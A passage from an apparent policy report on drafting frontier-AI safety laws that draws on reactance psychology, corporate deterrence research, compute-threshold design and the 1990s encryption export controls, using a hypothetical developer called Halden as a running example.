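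Anger matters to a regulator mainly if it changes what people do. Krpan and Dolan (2021), in *You Must Stay at Home!*, tested this in Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic. In their third study, 1,969 people each chose one official recommendation they could follow better, such as staying two metres from others. One group then read that they "absolutely must" follow it, another read a polite request they were free to refuse, and a third received no prompt. Three days later, the researchers asked how often they had followed it.

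| Average score | No prompt | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to autonomy (1–7) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Anger at the message (1–7) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Intention to comply (0–10) | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Reported compliance (0–4) | 1.87 | 2.04 | 1.83 |

People given the command were angrier and intended to comply less than those given the polite request, but they still intended to comply more than people given no prompt. The small difference in reported behaviour was no longer significant after Krpan and Dolan corrected for multiple comparisons. When they combined the results with those of their first study, the difference between a command and a request was close to zero, although the estimate was imprecise.

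In three experiments with 390 children at public swimming pools, Reich and Robertson (1979, *Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages*) found that explicit commands not to litter led to more littering than appeals to social norms did. A child can drop a wrapper in a moment of irritation, whereas Halden needs weeks and many people's agreement to release a model, so there is more time for anger to fade or for lawyers to object.

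Telling people what not to do can also provoke more reactance than telling them what to do. In one study, British students imagined doctors advising either that people "should not" drink above the safe limit or that they "should" drink within it. The two versions mean the same thing, but students who imagined hearing the "should not" version reported more reactance and thought the advice less legitimate. The gap was nearly a point on a seven-point scale, though only 38 students took part. In a larger experiment about red meat, the gap was just over half a point, and it disappeared among participants who had first written about a value important to them.

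The wording "Developers shall complete the tests before release" may cause slightly less irritation than "No developer may release an untested model". The difference may matter more in a press release than in the statute, which most engineers will never read. A drafter shouldn't change "shall" to "should" to make a legal duty sound gentler, because lawyers will read "should" as permission to refuse.

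### Rules that might still fall

People sometimes fight a restriction and sometimes persuade themselves that it is reasonable, a response psychologists call rationalisation. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction looks certain.

Their first experiment involved 76 undergraduates, who read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. Others read that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. Students told the change was certain approved of it more than those who read only about safety (a standardised effect of 0.26). Students told it was probable approved of it less (−0.18), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.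 The effects were 0.41 and −0.40 among frequent drivers, who had the most to lose, and close to zero among people who rarely drove.

The second experiment asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that a ban was certain in the United States cared less about using a phone while driving than people who read nothing about a ban. Those who read that it was only likely cared more. News of a ban in India had no such effect, so participants were probably responding to their own loss and not just inferring from the news whether a ban was a good idea. In *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science that if she can't change a restriction, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall".

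Miami seems to contradict this, because its ban was already in force. But Laurin and colleagues also treat a restriction as not absolute if it is hard to enforce or opponents might get it repealed. Miami residents could buy phosphates in the next county. Schumpe and Leander add that resistance tends to be strongest just before a restriction takes effect.

Rules for frontier AI have often been uncertain in this way. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation well before the Act was due to take effect. A company that can still win changes like that has good reason to keep fighting, whatever its managers feel. This could help explain why a company's opposition to a bill, such as OpenAI's to SB 53, poorly predicts how the company will behave once the law is settled.

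Both experiments measured attitudes, not compliance, and the restrictions were mild. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalise a very sudden or abhorrent rule, however certain it was. A drafter can reduce uncertainty by settling the main terms and the start date before announcing the rule. Barring appeals so that the rule looks final would be riskier, because a company that cannot challenge a rule lawfully has a better excuse for breaking it.

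A restriction may also attract less resentment if nobody draws attention to it. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) reports later experiments in which people responded favourably to restrictive policies when the restriction wasn't pointed out. An engineer might accept a new step in the release process without thinking of it as a loss of freedom. But Halden's lawyers will notice it at once, and so will any rival that wants to campaign against it.

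### Whether companies feel or calculate

A company can't get angry, and Halden's board might refuse to run the tests simply because the fine would cost less than a month's delay. If companies decide only by weighing costs, most of the evidence on reactance is irrelevant, and the drafter should concentrate on costs and penalties.

The makers of phosphate detergents fit that view quite well. One reformulated its brands for Miami almost immediately, but when Chicago passed a similar ban, the industry's trade association sued. A federal trial court struck the ban down in 1973 because making and distributing two versions of a product burdened interstate commerce too heavily, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Soap and Detergent Association v. City of Chicago* (1973). An appeals court reversed the ruling two years later. Cost is enough to explain both the reformulation and the lawsuit,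 although we can't learn everything the executives felt from a legal argument.

Evidence from nursing homes suggests that executives' emotions affect how they respond to the threat of penalties. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) studied 410 Australian homes that inspectors visited between 1988 and 1990. It compared each home's compliance with its director of nursing's answers to interview questions about the risk of penalties. A stronger perceived threat was associated with better compliance among managers with low emotionality, but with worse compliance among highly emotional managers.

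Makkai and Braithwaite found that threats worked no better on profit-making homes than on non-profit ones, and no better on managers who owned the business, although both differences would be expected if homes responded only to costs. Threats also worked no better on managers who thought about penalties a lot. Managers' feelings of guilt predicted later compliance better. Even so, Makkai and Braithwaite warn that it would be folly to conclude that regulation can work without penalties. In small organisations, they found some sign that executives complied better if they expected inspectors to catch them.

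These results apply most directly to small AI companies. A director of nursing probably controls much of what happens in a small nursing home, but the angry head of a large AI company has to convince lawyers, board members and investors before the company openly breaks the law, and then needs engineers who will go along with it. A founder who has voting control, or a small open-weight lab run by a few friends, faces fewer of these checks.

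The inspectors' attitude also affected compliance. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite, 1994) found that compliance in Australian homes fell after visits from teams that tended to stigmatise offenders and improved after visits from teams that practised "reintegrative shaming", condemning the breach while treating the offender as someone who can put it right. Homes with tolerant, understanding inspectors fell between the two.

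Managers' view of the rules may matter too, including whether they believe the authority behind them is entitled to obedience (legitimacy). *Managing in the Regulatory Thicket* reports that American nursing homes provided better service where managers thought the regulations fair and useful and the inspectors effective. This held for private homes, both for-profit and non-profit, but not for public ones. Managers of good homes may simply find it easier to like the rules.

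States are also organisations, and they often resist threats from stronger opponents. In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, Braithwaite (2018) argues that threats between states are as likely to produce defiance as compliance, and cites Cuba's long resistance to the United States. Yet he also describes the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States increased pressure step by step until the missiles were removed.

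Neither example shows that anger decided the outcome. A state or a company may refuse one demand because giving in would invite another. Halden might accept the cost of the tests but still fight the law because it expects a licensing system to follow. Its chief executive might also be furious, and an outsider would have trouble telling which motive mattered more.

The distinction affects what a regulator should do. If Halden is weighing costs, a higher penalty or a cheaper test will change its decision. If the person in charge is angry, a harsher threat could make matters worse. A board that isn't angry about the law may still oppose it if several of the company's best researchers are angry enough to threaten to leave, because losing them would hurt the business.

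### When punishment leads to more offending

Reactance can begin as soon as someone proposes a rule, whereas the criminologist Lawrence Sherman was interested in what happens after punishment. In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), he noted that punishment sometimes reduces later offending, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect. He called the increase "defiance" when it comes from a proud reaction to the punishment. This differs from open refusal because an offender could keep such defiance secret.

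Sherman set out four conditions for this reaction:

- The offender thinks the punishment is unfair, either because officials were disrespectful or because the penalty itself seems arbitrary or excessive.
- The offender has weak ties to the authority or to the community it represents.
- The offender takes the punishment as a rejection of them as a person and not as a judgment on what they did.
- The offender refuses to acknowledge the shame that the punishment caused.

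Suppose the state fines Halden for releasing an untested model, and the governor calls its founders reckless profiteers. In this example, all four conditions for defiance hold. Halden thinks the fine is unfair because it knows a larger rival received only a warning for the same breach. Its founders have no friends in state government and care much more about the opinion of open-source programmers. They take the governor's speech as an attack on who they are, and they tell their followers that the fine is a badge of honour.

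The result might have been different if the regulator had fined both companies, explained what the missing tests might have found and offered a way to correct the breach. Halden might still have disliked the fine, but its founders would have had less reason to treat it as persecution.

Sherman developed his theory for people who commit crimes, so applying it to a company requires care. A company's "shame" has to mean the shame of its managers or staff, who may disagree with one another. A fine could embarrass Halden's engineers even if its founders celebrate it.

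The size of the penalty may also affect the balance between deterrence and defiance. Braithwaite suggests that both increase with the severity of punishment, but that defiance is usually stronger until the punishment is severe enough for many people to give up resisting. He based this loosely on experiments with individuals, so a legislature cannot use it to work out how large a fine on an AI company should be.

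### When open refusal looks principled

Defiance damages a norm most when other developers admire the defiance. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that onlookers can feel reactance on behalf of others, although their physical response comes later than when they are threatened themselves. An open-source programmer whom the testing law doesn't cover might therefore sympathise with Halden, though she may not think Halden is acting on principle.

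John Rawls's account of civil disobedience helps someone drafting a safety rule imagine how a developer's refusal to comply would look to onlookers. Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy, by people who accept the legal consequences. He considers it justified only if the injustice is clear and serious and ordinary political appeals have failed. These are standards for how disobedience should be judged, so onlookers may not apply them.

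The American programmers who defied export controls in the 1990s by publishing encryption software come much closer to Rawls's description of civil disobedience than most of the file-sharers whom record companies later sued. The programmers acted openly and often gave the software away, while most of the file-sharers acted anonymously and got free music.

Halden's refusal would pass some of these tests and fail others. The company announces what it is doing and demands a change in the law, so the refusal is public and political. If it also pays the fine and hides nothing, it accepts the consequences. But Halden earns money by releasing its model early, which makes its motive hard to trust. Its shareholders bear the fine, while the chief executive who made the decision may gain a reputation for courage.

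The refusal also endangers other people. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon puts strangers at risk without their consent, whereas breaking a rule about a filing fee harms almost nobody. Halden's refusal is easier to condemn if the public understands what the tests are meant to find. The Covid-19 experiments give some support for explaining such dangers. In their second study, Krpan and Dolan found that the difference in felt threat between a command and no prompt was smaller among people who thought their choices could affect society.

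An individual would often look more principled than a company. A researcher might release a small open-weight model for free under her own name, then argue in court that the law restricts scientific publication. She may be wrong about the risk, but few people would accuse her of doing it for profit. A drafter who wants to avoid creating sympathetic opponents should look closely at how a rule treats people like her, even if its main targets are large companies.

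Meta's refusal to sign the EU's voluntary code was open defiance, but it wasn't civil disobedience because it broke no law. Other developers could still see it as an example to follow, particularly if they already thought the code was unfair.

### A checklist for the draft

A "yes" to any of these questions points to a part of the draft that may provoke resistance. The last column shows whose behaviour or attitudes the evidence describes.

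| Question | Possible change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule replace methods that developers already use and trust? | Accept existing methods that meet the same standard | Consumers in Miami; attitudes only |
| Does the rule or its announcement sound harsher than the duty requires? | Say what developers must do and explain the danger, but keep the duty clear | Individuals in experiments; mixed effects on behaviour |
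| Does the rule block the only route to something that developers value? | Offer a safer route to the same goal | Individuals in experiments |
| Could a company reasonably expect to defeat or weaken the rule before it starts? | Settle the main terms and date before the announcement | 334 people in two experiments; attitudes only |
| Does one person decide how a company will respond? | Talk to that person before threatening a penalty | Australian nursing homes |
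| Could two companies receive different penalties for the same breach? | Publish the reasons for each penalty and criticise the breach, not the people | Theory about individual offenders; Australian nursing homes |
| Could someone break the rule openly, gain nothing and harm nobody? | Narrow the rule or provide a quick appeal | Philosophical argument |

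## Deciding which developers a rule covers

A drafter can reduce resistance to a testing law by exempting most developers from it. Rules for frontier AI usually do this with a compute threshold, which the EU sets at 10²⁵ FLOP and California at 10²⁶. But the threshold gives companies close to it a reason to alter their models, and gives everyone below it an excuse to treat testing as other developers' responsibility.

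### What the threshold measures

A regulator can't observe how dangerous a model is before the model exists, so it needs a substitute measure. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give several reasons for using training compute. It tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Large amounts also cost so much that only well-funded companies reach the threshold. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts harm.

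For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction.

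Suppose Halden trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just below the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it. A model of the same size would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

Halden could also estimate the total number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they achieve. If 4,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 65 days at 40 per cent of top speed, the total is again about 9 × 10²⁴. At 45 per cent it is 1.01 × 10²⁵, so an error of five percentage points could change whether the rule covers Halden.

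Erben and colleagues report that the two methods' results can differ by up to a factor of two when someone has to guess part of the information. Even with full information, the formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵. A gap of that size would put a Halden model trained on 16 trillion tokens below the EU line by one method and above it by the other.

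Regulators depend on developers for these figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to verify them. As a result, outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, but it also puts the law's threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, which would mean the law covers none. Llama 3.1 was already within a factor of three of that threshold in 2024.

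### What a developer near the line might do

If Halden plans to use 17 trillion tokens, it could stop at 16.5 trillion and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would avoid the EU's duties for systemic-risk models by giving up 3 per cent of its training data and probably very little of the model's ability. A manager who looked only at costs would probably stop early.

Halden has reason to hesitate, because the Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and any later training might take the company over the threshold. Halden might also prefer customers to see it as one of the leading labs.

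The leading labs would find it much harder to avoid the rule this way. To get below the EU threshold, Meta would have had to cut the training compute for Llama 3.1 by about three-quarters. Companies somewhat behind the frontier need only a small change, so a drafter should expect most avoidance to come from them.

Developers could also exploit the rules for counting compute. When a developer combines several trained models into one, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest. They acknowledge that a developer could use this to hide compute, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

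### Compute spent after pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large dataset. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. If Halden uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning after its 15-trillion-token run, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the model exceeds the EU threshold.

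SB 53 also counts both kinds of later training. In the EU, AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that another model produces). SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Erben and colleagues' counting principle would exclude it because generating data doesn't directly change the model's parameters, though they note that the recital lists it.

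Neither law counts inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so a developer can improve the answers by using more compute on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every threshold regime it reviewed bases its duties on training compute, and none bases them on inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the EU's cutoff may therefore miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities.

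A developer could keep an older base model below the threshold and improve it with cheap methods or longer reasoning. This is a more serious problem than a company stopping training slightly early. Lowering the threshold to cover the improved model would also cover many weaker ones.

Someone else may do the later training, especially if the model is open-weight. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company modifying another's model can become a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For Halden's model, that threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a small team could afford, so the rule doesn't apply to most open-source programmers. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page says the guidelines aren't legally binding but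 will guide enforcement.

### Drones at 249 grams and chips for China

Hardware manufacturers faced numerical limits before AI developers did. In December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration began requiring hobbyists to register drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams). A task force had arrived at this figure by estimating the weight at which a falling drone would pose a substantial risk of killing someone it hit on the head.

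In 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI launched the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams, and advertised the fact. In Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams, DJI sold a version with a smaller battery that weighed 199. It clearly designed the drone around each country's law. American buyers of a later model, the Mini 3 Pro, could get a larger battery that raised the weight to about 290 grams, but they then had to register. Fine-tuning can similarly take an AI model over a threshold after its release.

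DJI avoided the registration rule without defying it. The company had earlier argued that regulators could safely set the weight limit much higher, but it then built a drone light enough to be exempt under the lower limit. This also served part of the rule's purpose, since a lighter drone does less damage when it falls.

The American limits on chip exports had a less helpful result. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its processing power and sold it in China as the A800. It similarly adapted the more powerful H100 and called that version the H800.

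A year later the department dropped data speed from the test, which brought both chips under the restrictions. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits, and in April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence to export that one too.

By then the redesigned chips had helped Chinese developers. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had lowered the number the rule measured while preserving much of the performance officials wanted to keep out of China.

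Nvidia didn't defy the rule either. It said publicly that the A800 met the government's test, and although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called the controls a failure, the company kept redesigning its products to comply. Officials still treated the redesigns as a challenge. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit and it still let China develop AI, she would restrict that chip the next day.

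Commercial motives are enough to explain both cases. DJI spared its customers some paperwork and Nvidia kept access to a large market. The executives may also have resented the rules, but they would probably have designed the same products if they hadn't.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI companies will also learn to design systems around regulatory categories, though the paper is conceptual and offers no data. If they do, the drafter needs to know whether a model that stays below the threshold is any safer. Halden's shorter training run would resemble DJI's lighter drone, because it would make the model very slightly less capable. Moving the same effort into inference would resemble Nvidia's redesign, because the measured number would fall while the capability remained.

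### How a clear line affects norms

When the threshold is a fixed number, every developer can tell whom the rule covers. Halden can work out before a training run whether it will have to test, and it can assume that its larger rivals are doing the same. An announcement can coordinate developers only if they share these expectations. A fixed threshold might also make skipping tests above it look worse, as legal limits did for other conduct in Lane and colleagues' experiments.

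A compute threshold also covers few developers, which makes coordination easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such a threshold places a light burden on the industry because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The threshold exempts university labs and start-ups. They would attract the most sympathy as opponents of a testing law, so a drafter gains a good deal by giving them no reason to oppose it.

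But the exempt companies may conclude that smaller models don't need testing. California's legislature foresaw part of this problem. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, says that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

The threshold can also look arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, accepts that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are sharp boundaries. Experts don't agree on where the boundary should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals for international agreements that would ban training above a certain amount of compute. The lowest limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times as much.

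CERRE (2025), a European think tank, objects that a threshold based on a single measure departs significantly from the AI Act's original principle of technological neutrality, under which the law regulated uses rather than particular techniques. A company whose model falls just over the line could find this persuasive, and Sherman includes penalties that seem arbitrary among the conditions for defiance. However, the evidence from AI developers is mostly lobbying and public statements, and a company can call a threshold unfair simply because it wants a higher one.

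### Attempts to move the line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵, for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. But they report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute would catch up with the tenfold increase in only about a year and a half.

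Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, better known for warning about AI's dangers, also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the classification. Support from both sides suggests that a drafter can raise a threshold without giving up on safety, as long as it still covers the most dangerous models.

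The Commission has moved slowly on revising the threshold. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of 27 July in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* keeps the figure of 10²⁵ and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

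The Commission changed a different compute threshold more easily because that one appears only in its guidelines, which the Commission could change without amending the Act. The threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an early working paper suggested 10²² FLOP. The final guidelines use 10²³.

California legislators narrowed SB 53 before it passed "to address opposition concerns", according to a State Assembly analysis. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether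 developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

Some developers have worried that the threshold covers too few models. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point but warned that the law might miss some powerful models. Governor Newsom had raised a similar concern about smaller models when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047.

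Developers would probably resist lowering a threshold more than raising it. Raising it releases some companies from a duty, whereas lowering it takes away a freedom that others already use, and reactance theory predicts resistance to such a loss. Frequent changes would also keep companies lobbying. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that developers can plan their training runs. They also consider tying the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its size, but warn that leading labs could then influence the rule by choosing what to disclose.

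### Revenue, capability and other triggers

SB 53's revenue test is one alternative to measuring compute. A company knows last year's revenue, its accountants can prove it, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid a safety law. Because the test counts affiliates' revenue, a large company can't escape the law by training its model in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales would fall below the threshold.

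An entity-based trigger applies to the developer as a whole instead of each model separately. It can be based on revenue or on annual spending on AI research. A spending test would cover a company that divided its compute among many models or moved it from pretraining to later stages, since the money would count either way. It would probably miss a small team that made someone else's open-weight model more dangerous.

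Capability comes closest to what the regulator cares about. The EU already uses it when a provider contests its model's classification. The provider can submit benchmark results, but under its guidelines the Commission doesn't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. However, nobody knows whether a model meets a capability trigger until someone has tested it, and a developer that wants to stay outside the law has little reason to test thoroughly.

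The number of users is another possible trigger. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure it, mainly for harms such as bias that grow as more people use a model. The number of users would be a poor trigger for Halden's biological weapons law, because a single user could be enough to cause a disaster.

| Trigger | Can a developer know before training? | A likely way to avoid it | What it could miss |
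|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Stop early or shift effort to inference | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Revenue | Yes | Train the model in a company with separate owners | Well-funded start-ups with few sales |
| Research spending | Yes | Classify the spending as something else | Small teams that modify other people's models |
| Capability | Only as a forecast | Test less thoroughly | Abilities that nobody tested for |
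| Number of users | Only as a forecast | Limit access or supply the model through other companies | Dangerous models with few users |

A drafter can use a compute threshold first and then a capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* assigns the two different functions, and *Beyond Training* still considers compute useful for a first screening. If crossing 10²⁵ FLOP only required Halden to notify the regulator and run a short set of tests, and heavier duties applied only after a worrying result, Halden would gain much less by stopping at 16.5 trillion tokens. The regulator would then have to make sure the short tests could detect worrying capabilities.

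## Restricting the release of models

If Halden's first tests suggest that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the state has to decide whether Halden may still release it. Reactance theory predicts more resistance to a release restriction than to other kinds of AI rule, because the restriction takes the final decision away from engineers who have published models before and expected to publish this one. A testing law adds work but leaves that decision with the developer.

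Many developers also have reasons besides money to publish. Scientists earn their reputations by releasing work that others can check and use, and open-source programmers tend to see sharing as part of doing their work well. Some people regard a limit on AI models as a limit on speech. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2024) calls government mandates and restrictions on innovation the most significant threats to AI as a means of expression. He also objects that large companies can cope with such rules while new ones can't. Yet he thinks companies should stop their models from giving instructions for biological weapons, so even a firm opponent of AI regulation may share the aim of Halden's law.

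The prediction comes from experiments on other people, and AI developers don't all think alike. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 28 July 2026 in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request concerns development more than release, but it suggests that many people at these companies would accept some limits on their work.

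### Bans, delays and other restrictions

A state could restrict the release of Halden's model in several ways, which leave the company with very different amounts of freedom.

| Restriction | What it means for Halden | What Halden can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | It may not release the model | Campaign for a change in the law |
| Delay | It must wait, for example for 30 days | Release the model on a known date |
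| Licence | It needs official approval first | Release the model if officials agree |
| Limited access | It may supply only approved users | Serve some customers and learn from their use |
| Court order | It must stop if a judge tells it to | Release the model unless the state proves its case |

Licensing and court-order systems can rely on the same evidence about a model, but if officials do nothing, a licensing system prevents Halden from releasing it and a court-order system does not. The court-order system therefore takes away less of the freedom that developers are used to, and it requires the state to justify a restriction.

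A restriction can also be stricter than its name suggests. A delay with no end date works like a ban. So does a rule that excludes only some users if the company can't tell which users they are.

### Encryption as a munition

Throughout the 1990s, American programmers fought a restriction on the release of strong encryption software, which the law then treated as a munition. Americans could use and sell it at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export it, because the government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages.

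Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. In 1991 a bill in the US Senate included a passage saying that communications companies should make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP before the bill could pass and gave the program away that June. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. The threat of restriction made him publish sooner, which is close to a boomerang effect.

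In 1993 customs investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. The investigation lasted almost three years and made him famous. In January 1996 federal prosecutors in California closed it without charging him and gave no reason.

Other programmers exploited a gap in the controls, which covered software on a disk but not the same code in a book. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer named Phil Karn that he could freely export a textbook containing encryption code, but then refused to let him export a disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. Some programmers wore T-shirts printed with an encryption program a few lines long and a warning that the shirt was a munition.

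Most of this involved avoiding the rule or challenging it lawfully. Exporting a book was legal, and people who wore the T-shirts to mock the rule took little risk. Zimmermann took a much larger risk, although he denied exporting anything himself.

Companies that wanted to sell abroad mostly accepted a limit on the length of encryption keys. They could get quick approval for products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, so the same search on the same machines would have taken more than 1,400 years. But in 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days. Better hardware made a fixed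 limit on key length obsolete, much as it does with a compute threshold.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the idea. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed. They objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm final deadline and gave refused applicants no way to appeal to a court.

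That victory stopped being a precedent in September 1999, when the appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing. Karn lost in a different trial court. Another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but by then the government had given up most of the controls.

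The government had loosened its export controls on encryption in two main steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary controls. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they told the government where it was.

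### What the programmers achieved

Zimmermann and his allies spread strong encryption abroad, and export licensing could not reverse that. They also showed how odd it was to allow the export of code in a book but not on a disk. But the government kept its controls for more than eight years after PGP appeared, so these actions alone didn't persuade it to relax them.

The terms of the 1996 change suggest that officials were mainly bargaining with companies. A company could promise to build key recovery in return for foreign sales, but this exchange offered nothing to a programmer giving software away. Software firms wanted to sell one product worldwide, and online shops needed customers to trust them with card numbers. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

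Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American exporters were losing sales to companies the controls didn't cover, and foreign buyers could get encryption anyway.

The influence of the courts is harder to separate from that of commerce. The White House announced the second loosening four months after the appeal judges sided with Bernstein, and officials may have wanted to avoid a final defeat. But by then they were also under heavy pressure from industry. After Judge Patel's first rulings, when officials had less reason to give way to companies, they kept the licensing system and moved it to another department.

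An AI developer who breaks a release restriction hoping to repeat this success would therefore be copying what was probably its least important cause. Defiance helped most where it showed that the controls were already failing for other reasons.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

One person could write the encryption program PGP at home, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A government is therefore much more likely to find a frontier model before its release than it was to find the next encryption program. This advantage shrinks once the model exists, because copying its weights costs very little and modifying them costs far less than training them.

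Developers couldn't publish a large model's weights as a printed book. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which would fill more than 60 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for weights than for source code. The judges in Bernstein's case reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, but stressed that they were not treating all software as expressive. Nobody reads a list of model weights to learn what its author thinks, although a court could still protect publication for other reasons.

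Foreign supply is a closer parallel with encryption. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). If users can download an equally dangerous foreign model, blocking the release of Halden's model protects fewer people, while Halden loses just as much. But far fewer organisations can produce such a model than could write encryption software, so an agreement among a few governments might still restrict the supply.

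The largest difference is in the possible harm. Encryption mainly protects its users, and exporting it did harm because the authorities could no longer overhear criminals and hostile states that used it. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could contribute directly to mass killing. If the government was wrong to loosen encryption controls, it lost some intelligence, but wrongly loosening controls on Halden's model could be much worse.

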